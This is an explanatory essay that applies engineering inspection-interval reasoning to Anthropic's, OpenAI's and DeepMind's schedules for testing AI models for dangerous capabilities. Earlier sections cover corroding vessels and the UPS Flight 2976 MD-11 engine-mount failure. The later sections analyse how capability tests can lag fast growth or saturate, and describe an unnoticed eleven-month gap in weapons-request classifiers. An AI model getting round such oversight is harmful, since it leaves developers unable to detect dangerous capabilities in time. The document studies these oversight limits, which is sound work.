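The next inspection is due after half the remaining life, as with cracks, or after a fixed maximum, normally ten years for vessels, whichever comes first.

Suppose the vessel's wall was 12.0 mm thick when new, 11.2 mm after ten years and 10.0 mm after 20. It has lost an average of 0.10 mm a year overall, but 0.12 mm a year over the second decade, so the cautious choice is to use the higher rate. With 2.0 mm of spare thickness, the remaining life is 2.0/0.12, or about 16.7 years, and the next inspection is due in half that time, 8.3 years. If corrosion continues at the same rate, the intervals between later inspections will get shorter.

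| Age of vessel | Wall thickness | Spare thickness | Remaining life | Next inspection due in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 16.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 28.3 years | 9.0 mm | 1.0 mm | 8.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 32.5 years | 8.5 mm | 0.5 mm | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |

Setting the inspection interval at half the remaining life protects against a corrosion rate that rises after the last measurement. If the rate doubled to 0.24 mm a year just after the 20-year inspection, the wall would reach 8.0 mm on the day of the next one. If the engineer had used the 20-year average of 0.10 mm a year, the next inspection would have come after ten years, and at the doubled rate the wall would have thinned to 7.6 mm by then.

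The method works best where corrosion is fairly even. Inspectors measure thickness at chosen points, and a deep pit between those points can go through a wall whose average thickness looks safe. The calculation also doesn't account for stress-corrosion cracking, which can break a pipe that has lost almost no metal.

The same calculation for a concrete slab shows how much the inspection interval depends on the starting margin. Suppose, for simplicity, that corrosion takes a steady 0.5% of a connection's original strength each year. If the connection starts with 1.75 times the strength it needs to hold its load, it can lose 43% of that strength, which takes 86 years, and the inspection interval could be half that, or 43 years. If it starts with only 1.05 times the strength it needs, the same corrosion uses up the margin in 9.5 years, and the interval is less than five. At Surfside nobody knew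 the corrosion rate, and nobody had worked out the margin since the original design, which had got it wrong.

When a vessel's wall is thinner than required, the operator has to repair the vessel, retire it or lower the pressure, which reduces the thickness the wall needs. Cutting the example vessel's pressure by 10% at 20 years would reduce the required thickness to about 7.2 mm and extend its remaining life from 16.7 to about 23 years. The equivalent at Surfside would have been to remove the planters, sand and paving from the pool deck and prop the slab from the garage until engineers had strengthened it.

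## UPS Flight 2976: an inspection interval extended past the part's life

Nobody had calculated an inspection interval for the pool deck at Surfside, but engineers had followed the damage tolerance rules for the engine mounts of the MD-11, a three-engined McDonnell Douglas jet that airlines now use as a freighter. They had listed the critical parts, analysed how those parts would crack, and set a time for the first special inspection.

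On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 bound for Honolulu lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft rose about 30 feet (9 m), struck a warehouse roof and crashed in an industrial area beyond the runway. It had made 21,043 flights, and the special inspection of the part that broke was not due until about 29,200 flights.

The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, according to NTSB chair Homendy's *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (2026). The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* and many news stories give 14 deaths instead of 15, because one of the injured died 51 days after the crash.

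### How the engine came off

The pylon is the arm that joins an engine to the wing. At its rear mount, two metal fittings are bolted together, and each ends in a lug, a thick ring with a hole through it. A single steel bearing sits in both holes. It consists of a ball inside a collar called the race. A bolt through the ball fastens the lugs to a fork-shaped fitting under the wing. The bearing helps spread the load evenly over the two lugs.

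The race had a groove about 6 mm wide around its inside to carry grease. The NTSB's laboratory work and the account in Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) give this sequence:

1. Fatigue cracks started all the way round the edge of the groove and grew outwards through the race. They made up about 75% of the broken surface, and the rest gave way by overload. The race was now in two halves, front and back.
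2. The broken race no longer spread the load properly, and fatigue cracks started at the holes in the lugs.
3. The pull on the cracked lugs was highest as the nose came up for take-off. Both lugs broke.
4. The engine and pylon swung forwards and up, tore free, and passed over the rear of the fuselage.

Each lug broke in two places, and the laboratory found fatigue cracks at three of the four breaks. The fourth, on the outboard side of the front lug, came from overload alone, so that side probably held until the others could no longer carry their share of the load.

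The MD-11 had two other engines, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* of January 2026 did not explain why the aircraft hardly climbed. The flight recorder showed small disturbances in the tail engine just after the left engine came off. The NTSB is studying how the loss of the left engine and its pylon affected the aircraft's performance and handling.

### Ten earlier failures

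Investigators found ten earlier failures of this bearing on MD-11s, the first 23 years before the accident. The table combines Aviation Week's account with flight counts from AVweb's *Guest Post*, an opinion article by a former Boeing safety engineer. The article contradicts hearing testimony on how McDonnell Douglas classified the lugs, but its flight count for September 2007 matches Aviation Week's.

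| Date | Flights | What mechanics found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | Race broken in half; front lug bent, leaving a 0.8 mm gap between the tops of the lugs | Boeing recommended a new bearing at once and a new mount at the next heavy maintenance. Investigators found no sign of a safety review |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | Broken race on a FedEx aircraft | FedEx told the FAA. Boeing approved the replacement, apparently without knowing that the old bearing had broken |
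| September 2007 | 6,058 | Broken race and a cracked lug | Boeing recommended a new mount, because the crack was too big to grind out. Its safety board found no safety issue |
| October 2008 and February 2009 | 11,172 and 13,650 | Broken races; one report from this period also described a bent lug and a 0.7 mm gap | Boeing treated one report as an extension of the 2007 case and revised its advice to airlines in 2011 |

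The flight counts show when mechanics found each break, so the races had failed at some earlier time.

Nobody outside the investigation had a full list of the ten failures. Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, heard about seven, and the FAA heard about four. Only two were reported to both, and the latest, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was reported to neither.

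Boeing's records are incomplete too. The company no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and Scott Hirsch, its senior director of fleet operations, could not tell the hearing how his predecessors had decided which cases to report. He said all the cases would be reportable today.

The volume of reports may also have hidden the pattern. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year under a 2005 agreement. About half describe potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives. In 2007 the agreement allowed Boeing to add a new failure to an old case it had already judged harmless. Today each failure would open its own case, and several similar cases could prompt the FAA to do its own review.

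### What Boeing told the airlines

Boeing wrote about the bearing in a service letter, which usually carries routine information, rather than in a service bulletin like those it had issued for the 737's lap joints.

The May 2008 letter described one broken race, from September 2007, but did not mention that the same mechanics had found a cracked lug. It recommended a redesigned bearing without the groove and said airlines' existing inspections were enough to detect a complete failure of the race. UPS's engineers read the letter and decided to do nothing.

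The 2011 revision covered four failures on three aircraft, again without mentioning lug damage, although Boeing had by then received reports of two bent lugs and a cracked one. Boeing said that a broken race would not endanger the flight, and asked mechanics to check whether the race was sticking out of the lugs. It recommended the new bearing only where the old one needed replacing, and even then airlines could fit another of the old type. UPS again took no action.

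Boeing's judgement also seems to conflict with the mount's earlier history. Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas had called failure of the race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. The bulletin came a year after an American Airlines DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The NTSB traced the crash to damage mechanics had done with a forklift while reattaching the engine. According to Guzzetti, they had removed the engine to inspect this bearing.

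UPS has a strong interest in blaming the letters. David Springer, its senior director of engineering, testified that the airline relied on Boeing to judge whether a problem was critical to safety. Its director of quality assurance said that UPS would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs. This is plausible, since neither letter gave readers a reason to connect the bearing with the lugs. But one of the failures reported after the 2008 letter was on a UPS aircraft, and *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the airline never required the closer bearing inspections that Boeing had recommended. UPS replied that these inspections were never compulsory. Guzzetti thinks that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, all contributed to the accident.

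### Two lugs on one bearing

In 2007 Boeing gave the FAA three reasons for treating the broken race as harmless. Its analysis of a crack in a lug showed "practically no growth". If one lug failed, the other would hold the engine. Mechanics would find any problem because they looked at the mount every 30 months.

The crack that prompted the review was already evidence against the first reason, because it had taken no more than 6,058 flights to grow too large to grind out. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that the actual crack in the lug never came up in the review process between Boeing and the agency. If it had, she said, the review might well have reached a different judgement.

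Relying on the second lug was a fail-safe argument, like the one Boeing had made for the spare chord in the Dan-Air 707's tailplane. The argument works if whatever breaks the first lug leaves the second in good condition. But the same bearing loaded both lugs, so a broken race could damage both at once, and on Flight 2976 both had fatigue cracks before either broke. An analysis that removed one lug and checked the strength of an undamaged one would not have accounted for this.

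The third reason depended on how airlines scheduled their inspections. Boeing assumed a general visual inspection and a detailed inspection, each every 60 months, staggered so that one took place every 30 months. UPS's programme set both intervals at 72 months. According to the NTSB, mechanics last did either inspection on this mount on 28 October 2021, four years and a week before the accident. Under Boeing's schedule, they would have inspected it again in about April 2024.

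That visual check might not have helped. The race sits inside the lugs, and the fork-shaped fitting hides most of the area, so a visual check could reveal a broken race only after the two halves had moved far enough to stick out. If the race was already broken in October 2021, the inspection missed it. If it broke later, the mount went from a broken race to a lost engine in less than one inspection interval. Neither NTSB update says when the race broke.

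Mechanics had also greased the pylon bearings on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the crash. This lubrication was due every 24 months or 4,800 flight hours, and its schedule was not based on crack growth.

### A bearing outside the rules

Rohr, the pylon supplier, did the damage tolerance analysis during the MD-11's development. It classed the lugs as principal structural elements, the parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft, but left out the bearing. As a result, the lugs were subject to compulsory inspections based on fatigue analysis, while the bearing was covered by greasing, visual checks and a service letter.

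Taken by itself, the choice was defensible, because a bearing with a split race stays in place and the engine stays attached. An FAA witness at the hearing, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, accepted that a failed bearing does not directly break the lugs, but said it seemed to reduce their resistance to fatigue, "and therefore it should be considered a PSE" (principal structural element).

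Under the witness's reasoning, these lists would include any part whose failure changes the loads on a principal structural element, unless inspectors were sure to find the failure quickly. Engineers would have to consider more than the flight on which a part breaks, because the harm may come thousands of flights later, through another part.

Leaving the bearing out also undermined the analysis of the lugs, because a lug holding a sound bearing carries different loads from one holding a split race. Suppose a crack in an evenly loaded lug would take 58,520 flights to become critical, and the exponent m in the Paris law is 3. If the broken race raised the stress range at the edge of the hole by half, the crack would grow 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as fast and become critical in about 17,300 flights. If the stress range doubled, the crack would become critical in about 7,300.

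These numbers are illustrative, but they show why counting flights from the aircraft's first day could not work. Fast crack growth begins when the race breaks, which can happen at any age. If the race broke at 12,000 flights and doubled the stress range, the lug would fail at about 19,300 flights, even if its crack had not grown before the race broke.

### From 19,900 flights to 29,260

The lugs' first non-destructive inspection was originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing applied to the FAA to raise the inspection thresholds for 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11, including the lugs. (AVweb's guest article dates the request to 2015.) The new threshold for the lugs was 29,260 flights, 47% higher than the original. Boeing supported the increase with a fatigue life calculated from certification data, and the FAA approved it.

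Mechanics had found a crack in one of these lugs at 6,058 flights, about a fifth of the new threshold. All five bearing failures with a known flight count had been found before 13,700 flights. A crude rule would be to halve the flight count of the earliest known failure, as the Air Force halves a crack's growth time. That would have put the first inspection at about 3,000 flights.

At the hearing, Homendy pointed out that these failures had occurred before even the original threshold. She said Boeing had relied on data from the 1980s and early 1990s, and that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". An FAA witness replied that the agency depends on the applicant for the data behind such a request.

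The FAA's review is supposed to consider service experience, including Boeing's safety reports. But Boeing had grouped the failures it did report into a single case, which it closed as harmless in 2007. That judgement probably affected the decision by keeping the bearing off the list of safety problems and later making the lugs' service history look trouble-free when Boeing asked for a longer inspection interval.

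Thresholds can also come down. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model MD–11 and –11F Airplanes* (2007) reduced several of them after a revised damage tolerance analysis, six months before mechanics found the cracked lug. One fell from 19,000 flights to 10,200, and the repeat inspection interval for another part fell from 10,000 to 3,200. The order identifies the parts only by number, so it is unclear whether the rear lugs were among them. Boeing asked for extra time to carry out the new inspections because about 50 aircraft had already passed 10,000 flights, and the FAA gave airlines at least 24 months.

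### Whether the old threshold would have caught it

Under the old threshold, mechanics would have had to inspect the lugs by 19,900 flights, 1,143 before the accident. The MD-11 entered service in 1990, so this aircraft had averaged at least 600 flights a year. At that rate, the inspection would have been due less than two years before the crash. Under the new threshold, it was still more than 8,000 flights away.

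It is tempting to conclude that the extension caused the accident, but several facts needed for that conclusion are missing:

- **When the lug cracks started.** If they grew from a detectable size to fracture in fewer than 1,143 flights, an inspection at 19,900 would have found sound lugs. The next one would have come too late unless the repeat interval was very short.
- **How well the inspection would have worked.** The cracks began at the edges and walls of the holes, where the bearing sits. Local radio station Z93 Country (2026) reports that a Boeing engineer told the hearing it would not have been possible to check the lugs for damage if the bearings in them had failed. He was explaining why airlines could not fly grounded MD-11s to another airport. If the old inspection left the bearing in place, it might have had the same difficulty.
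- **Whether mechanics would have noticed the race.** An inspector working close to the lugs with special equipment might have seen a protruding race without finding any crack. That would have been enough to prompt a repair, provided the race had moved by then.

The extension removed the only compulsory inspection that might have found the cracks before the accident. But even the old threshold set the first inspection more than 13,000 flights after the point in its life at which another MD-11 had a cracked lug.

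### Fractured races on three more aircraft

After the crash, UPS checked the remaining 26 MD-11s in its fleet and found broken bearing races on three. In each case the race had moved out of the lugs (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). All three aircraft were in a programme that Boeing had said was sufficient to find this damage.

At the hearing, UPS suggested that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure. Homendy stopped the question as speculative. The three broken races suggest that UPS overstated its case, since mechanics can find at least some failures once the race has moved. But the mechanics who found those three were looking for that specific fault, days after it had destroyed an aircraft.

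### The grounding and the terms for return

UPS stopped flying its MD-11s on 7 November 2025, on Boeing's recommendation. The next day the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and made any repairs by a method the FAA approved. On 14 November it extended the order to the DC-10, which has a similar mount. UPS later retired its whole MD-11 fleet.

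In April 2026 the office of Rep. McGarvey, who represents Louisville in Congress, asked the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently (Rep. McGarvey's office, 2026). Its letter cited at least ten accidents since 1990 in which an MD-11 was damaged beyond repair, many of them unrelated to the engine mounts. The FAA instead approved Boeing's plan for a return to service in May. Operators must fit new spherical bearings and inspect the mounts more often.

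Replacing the bearing is the stronger of the two measures because the redesigned race has no groove for the cracks to start from. More frequent inspections still depend on seeing damage in a hard-to-see place. Boeing had offered the redesigned bearing since 2008. The FAA also said at the hearing that it was considering life limits, as in the safe-life approach.

FedEx removed the pylons from its parked aircraft and shipped them to Memphis and Indianapolis for the work (Kulisch, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). It resumed flights in May and plans to keep the MD-11 until 2032. Western Global Airlines, the only other remaining operator, put its first MD-11 back into service on 23 May.

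### The May 2026 hearing and the final report

The NTSB held its hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026, after MD-11s had started flying again. The first day covered how airlines, Boeing and the FAA report and judge faults found in service, and the second covered the design rules for pylons. FAA witnesses said that the current rules address pylon loss mainly in certain emergency landings, where the chief concern is spilled fuel. UPS argued in a later submission that the crash was inevitable once the pylon had separated.

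The NTSB has not yet decided how much each of these failures contributed. In its closing remarks, the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to finish within 18 months of the accident, by May 2027. The investigation was still open on the first anniversary, according to LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15*, and the board had published neither a probable cause nor its final safety recommendations.

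## Scheduled testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities

Some AI companies also run scheduled inspections. They test their models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots, for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a level of dangerous ability named in the company's policy, called a capability threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards.

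The most explicit schedule came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its first policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, shows how the schedule worked.

### What a capability threshold is

One threshold in that version was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached the weapons threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state groups.

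The threshold has the same role in this schedule as the critical crack size in an aircraft's inspection schedule. Two engineers with the same figures will calculate the same critical crack size, but nobody can calculate when help becomes "significant", so Anthropic's staff have to judge it from test results and expert advice.

### Fourfold effective compute, or six months

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model trained with twice as much computation, by methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Under version 2.2, Anthropic worked in three steps:

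1. It compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. A new assessment was due if effective compute had risen fourfold, or if six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated.
2. It ran the full assessment, ideally within about a month. Staff tested the model without its safety training, tried to draw out its best performance, and made an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round.
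3. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether the model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not show that it was, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed.

The last step is cautious in the same way as the Air Force's assumption that a crack just below the detectable size remains after every clean inspection. Anthropic took this last step in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold.

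Anthropic set the six-month limit because developers keep improving a model after its main training, and it had no way to measure those improvements except by elapsed time. The compute trigger had an advantage over the time limit because it tracked the model's growth directly, as counting flights instead of hours would have tracked crack growth in Aloha's 737s.

In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), training computation triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold rise then takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and a fourfold rise takes 3.8 months, so the compute trigger brings the test forward even if no one has noticed the acceleration.

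The trigger was only as good as the measurement behind it, however, and Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question.

### The safety margin in the first version

The 2023 policy had the same fourfold trigger but a three-month limit. Anthropic also intended its tests to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would need at least a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold.

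That buffer left room for only one test before the model reached the threshold. The test came after a fourfold rise, when the model could still grow by half before reaching it, and the next test would have come too late. To get two chances, as under the Air Force's rule, Anthropic would have needed a sixteenfold buffer or a test after every 2.4-fold rise.

Anthropic did not fully achieve even the sixfold buffer. Its log of policy changes lists its shortcomings in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. In one domain the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, because the company's methods could not predict it with confidence. Some tests also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. A poor result may then reflect the test more than the model, just as an inspector who doesn't strip the paint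 may miss a crack.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three-month limit between tests to six months and dropped the sixfold figure for its safety buffer. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to know how large the buffer should be. Better inspections can justify a longer interval, but engineers who lengthen an interval recalculate the safety margin, which Anthropic could not do without a figure for its buffer.

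### Other developers and the European code

Google DeepMind and OpenAI set similar rules at first. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for testing whenever effective compute doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The last column below assumes ninefold growth a year.

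| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time limit | Months to reach that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | None fixed | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 7.6 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6 months | 7.6 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months | 9.8 |

The companies described the same kind of risk, but their compute triggers differed by a factor of three. None published a growth calculation to explain its choice.

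OpenAI and Google DeepMind both later dropped the numbers. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI tied tests to releases and to unusually large gains in capability. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised regular tests with an "alert threshold" set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next round. This is close to the reasoning behind a repeat inspection interval, but outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is low enough without knowing the time between tests.

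The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess a model before release and run lighter tests during development at trigger points they define. For their most capable models, they generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

### Risk reports since February 2026

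Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps that interval. Each report covers all released models and any internal model the company judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

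Anthropic's main technical reason for the change was that it could not tell how dangerous its models were. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), it found that the available biology tests could neither prove nor rule out a high risk. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating its researchers' work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

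The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Under version 2.2 it had promised to pause training if it could not secure a model that needed stronger protection. Under version 3.4 it promises to delay development only if it clearly leads its competitors or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures. It may still pause in other circumstances but is not required to.

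Anthropic kept changing the research threshold itself. In version 3.0, it would consider the threshold crossed when a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold would be crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI, and looked likely to accelerate further. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". An aircraft engineer who changed the definition of critical crack size twice in five months would have to recalculate every inspection interval that depended on it.

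### What outside reviewers made of it

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The older versions were also voluntary, and Anthropic had changed them too. But the new policy replaces the fourfold trigger, a number that outsiders could hold the company to, with the phrase "significantly more capable", which is too vague for that.

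METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of the first risk report that covers automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

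Reviewers have had uneven access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR later got far more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

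### A worked interval for task length

A testing schedule can be checked against how fast AI capabilities are growing. METR tracks this growth with its time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic were about four months.

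If the doubling time is T, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in time t. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some time horizon, and the developer sets a warning level at a quarter of it. The horizon has to double twice to go from the warning level to the dangerous one, which takes 2T. Under the rule of inspecting at half the available time, the interval is therefore T.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time from warning to danger | Interval at half that time |
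|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 12.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 89 days | just over 4 times | 5.8 months | 2.9 months |

A six-month interval would have been short enough for the slowest of these rates. With a four-month doubling time, it guarantees only one test between the warning level and the dangerous level, though sometimes there would be two. With an 89-day doubling time, a model line could go from below the warning level to the dangerous level between two tests. Anthropic's range of three to six months therefore runs from reasonable to too long, depending on which estimate is right.

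Growth comes in steps rather than smoothly as in the table, because each new model brings all its gains at once. Testing before each release therefore matters more than testing on a fixed schedule, and developers do run pre-release tests. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release in September 2026. These tests were not meant to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

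### Where the calculation breaks down

A crack gets easier to find as it grows, but an AI model's progress eventually stops showing up on a capability test because the model already solves nearly everything in it.

METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose the warning level were eight hours, the upper end of the 2-to-8-hour tasks that Anthropic once used as an early checkpoint, and the dangerous level were 32 hours. Both figures are illustrative, since Anthropic never defined a threshold in hours. The developer would lose reliable readings at the 16-hour level, halfway through the warning period, and would have none for the last four months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had already reached this point.

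Measurement errors do less harm than errors in the growth rate, as they do for cracks. In March 2026 METR corrected a fault in its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the figures double every four months, that moves the date when models reach any given level by at most 1.3 months.

The growth rate has also changed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the newest models were above the trend it had fitted to its cyber-attack tasks. In November, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to staff using unreleased models to help build the next ones.

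If the test interval allows two chances to detect a dangerous capability, the developer still gets at least one when capabilities grow up to twice as fast as estimated. At 1.9 times the estimated rate, the developer has almost no chance of a second test in time. At 2.8 times, the model reaches the dangerous level after 0.7 of an interval, so the developer could miss it. Crack growth also accelerates, but engineers can use the Paris law to predict by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its case on misaligned models.

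The threshold is hard to locate with this estimate, because Anthropic sets it at a doubling of the rate of progress and METR's interval runs from well below a doubling to well above it. METR's baseline may also differ from Anthropic's, which has to exclude significant help from AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it describes, and with a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 in between.

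If nobody can inspect often enough, the remaining option is to slow the growth, as a refinery operator lowers the pressure in a thinning vessel. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws that include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic has introduced a six-week delay, to be reviewed in January. In the example with a four-month doubling time, a single six-week delay stretches the eight months between warning and danger to about 9.4, while halving the growth rate would stretch them to 16.

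### A capability is not a defect

A crack is a defect that weakens a part, whereas a capability lets a model do more, including more harm. The testing schedule tracks how much damage people could do with the model, or the model could do by itself, if the safeguards failed. On a bridge, the closest equivalent is the weight of the traffic, and the safeguards correspond to the strength of the steel.

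Capability growth also differs from crack growth because a crack lengthens while the part is in service, whereas a trained model stays the same until its developer changes it. The trend lines mostly compare one model with its successors. Only the improvements that accumulate around a finished model, such as better tools and prompts, resemble growth in service, and Anthropic accounted for those with a calendar interval because it could not measure them.

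Testing a model late is less serious than inspecting a Comet airliner's cabin late, because crossing a capability threshold causes no immediate damage. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict or withdraw it, though it cannot recall a stolen copy.

Capability tests are not designed to find defects in a model's safeguards. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filter programs that help block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it lasted almost twice as long as the longest interval between risk reports. A test of what the model can do with its safeguards off would have given the same result with or without the gap.

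## Candidates for a measurable, growing defect in AI systems

An inspection interval is worth calculating only for a defect that starts small and grows. A gap in a filter, like the one Anthropic disclosed, is either present or absent, so it doesn't fit this description. Four kinds of AI fault look more like cracks: predictive models that lose accuracy as the world changes, shifts in a model's character during training, drift within a long conversation, and changes from one model version to the next.

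Inspection works on cracks because engineers can measure them, find them early and know the law that governs their growth. It also depends on the structure holding while a crack grows, and on someone acting on the result. None of the four candidates meets all five conditions, but the simplest, a predictive model going out of date, comes close.

### Predictive models that go out of date

Hospitals, airlines and banks use models trained on past records to forecast delays and prices. These models stay the same while the world changes. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how this degrades their forecasts, using four common types of model and 32 datasets. The datasets covered weather in Basel, patient delays at four clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares, and none contained sudden jumps.

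Each trial trained a model on data from the year before a random date, then tested it on data from some time later. The relative error is the model's error at that age divided by its error when new, so a value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. The error grew with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data.

Some models degraded no faster than linearly, and an engineer could set an inspection interval for those. Vela and colleagues count a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2. If the error starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 a month, it reaches that limit after 20 months. If ordinary variation hides any rise smaller than 0.25, the decline becomes detectable after five months, leaving 15 months before the limit. An engineer who inspects at half that interval would check the model every seven and a half months.

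Other models got worse without such warning. A neural network that forecast the weather stayed accurate for a year and then became much less accurate, and nothing in the data explained why. Ridge regression, a simpler method, stayed accurate on the same data. If the neural network had been checked every seven and a half months, the first check would have found nothing wrong, and the second would have come about three months after its accuracy began to fall.

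There is no growth law for this kind of decay. *Drift Happens* (2026) plots "forgetting curves", which show accuracy against the time since a model's training data ended, averaged over many end dates so that one difficult period does not distort the result. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a similar decline in a model trained once, in January 2012, which fell steadily behind one that its developers updated every month. These curves describe decay that has already happened. Engineers can apply Paris law constants measured on a specimen to a wing, but no one can apply one model's curve to another model. Vela and colleagues found that even the random numbers used to start training can change how a model ages.

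Measurement is also delayed, because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI, treats late or biased outcome records as a normal constraint on monitoring. If outcomes in the example above took 12 months to arrive, the decline would become measurable at month 17 instead of month 5. Three months would remain, and the inspection interval would shrink to six weeks.

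Maintainers have something like an inspection programme. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for tracking changes in medical data, advises scheduled retraining and alarm levels based on the trend, so that maintenance starts before the model becomes unsafe. But a retrained model may lose abilities it had, and Vela and colleagues report that many high-risk industries avoid automating retraining. Inspection can still manage this candidate defect where decline is gradual and outcomes are known quickly, but nobody can yet tell in advance which models will decline gradually.

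### Grokking, and a quantity that grows out of sight

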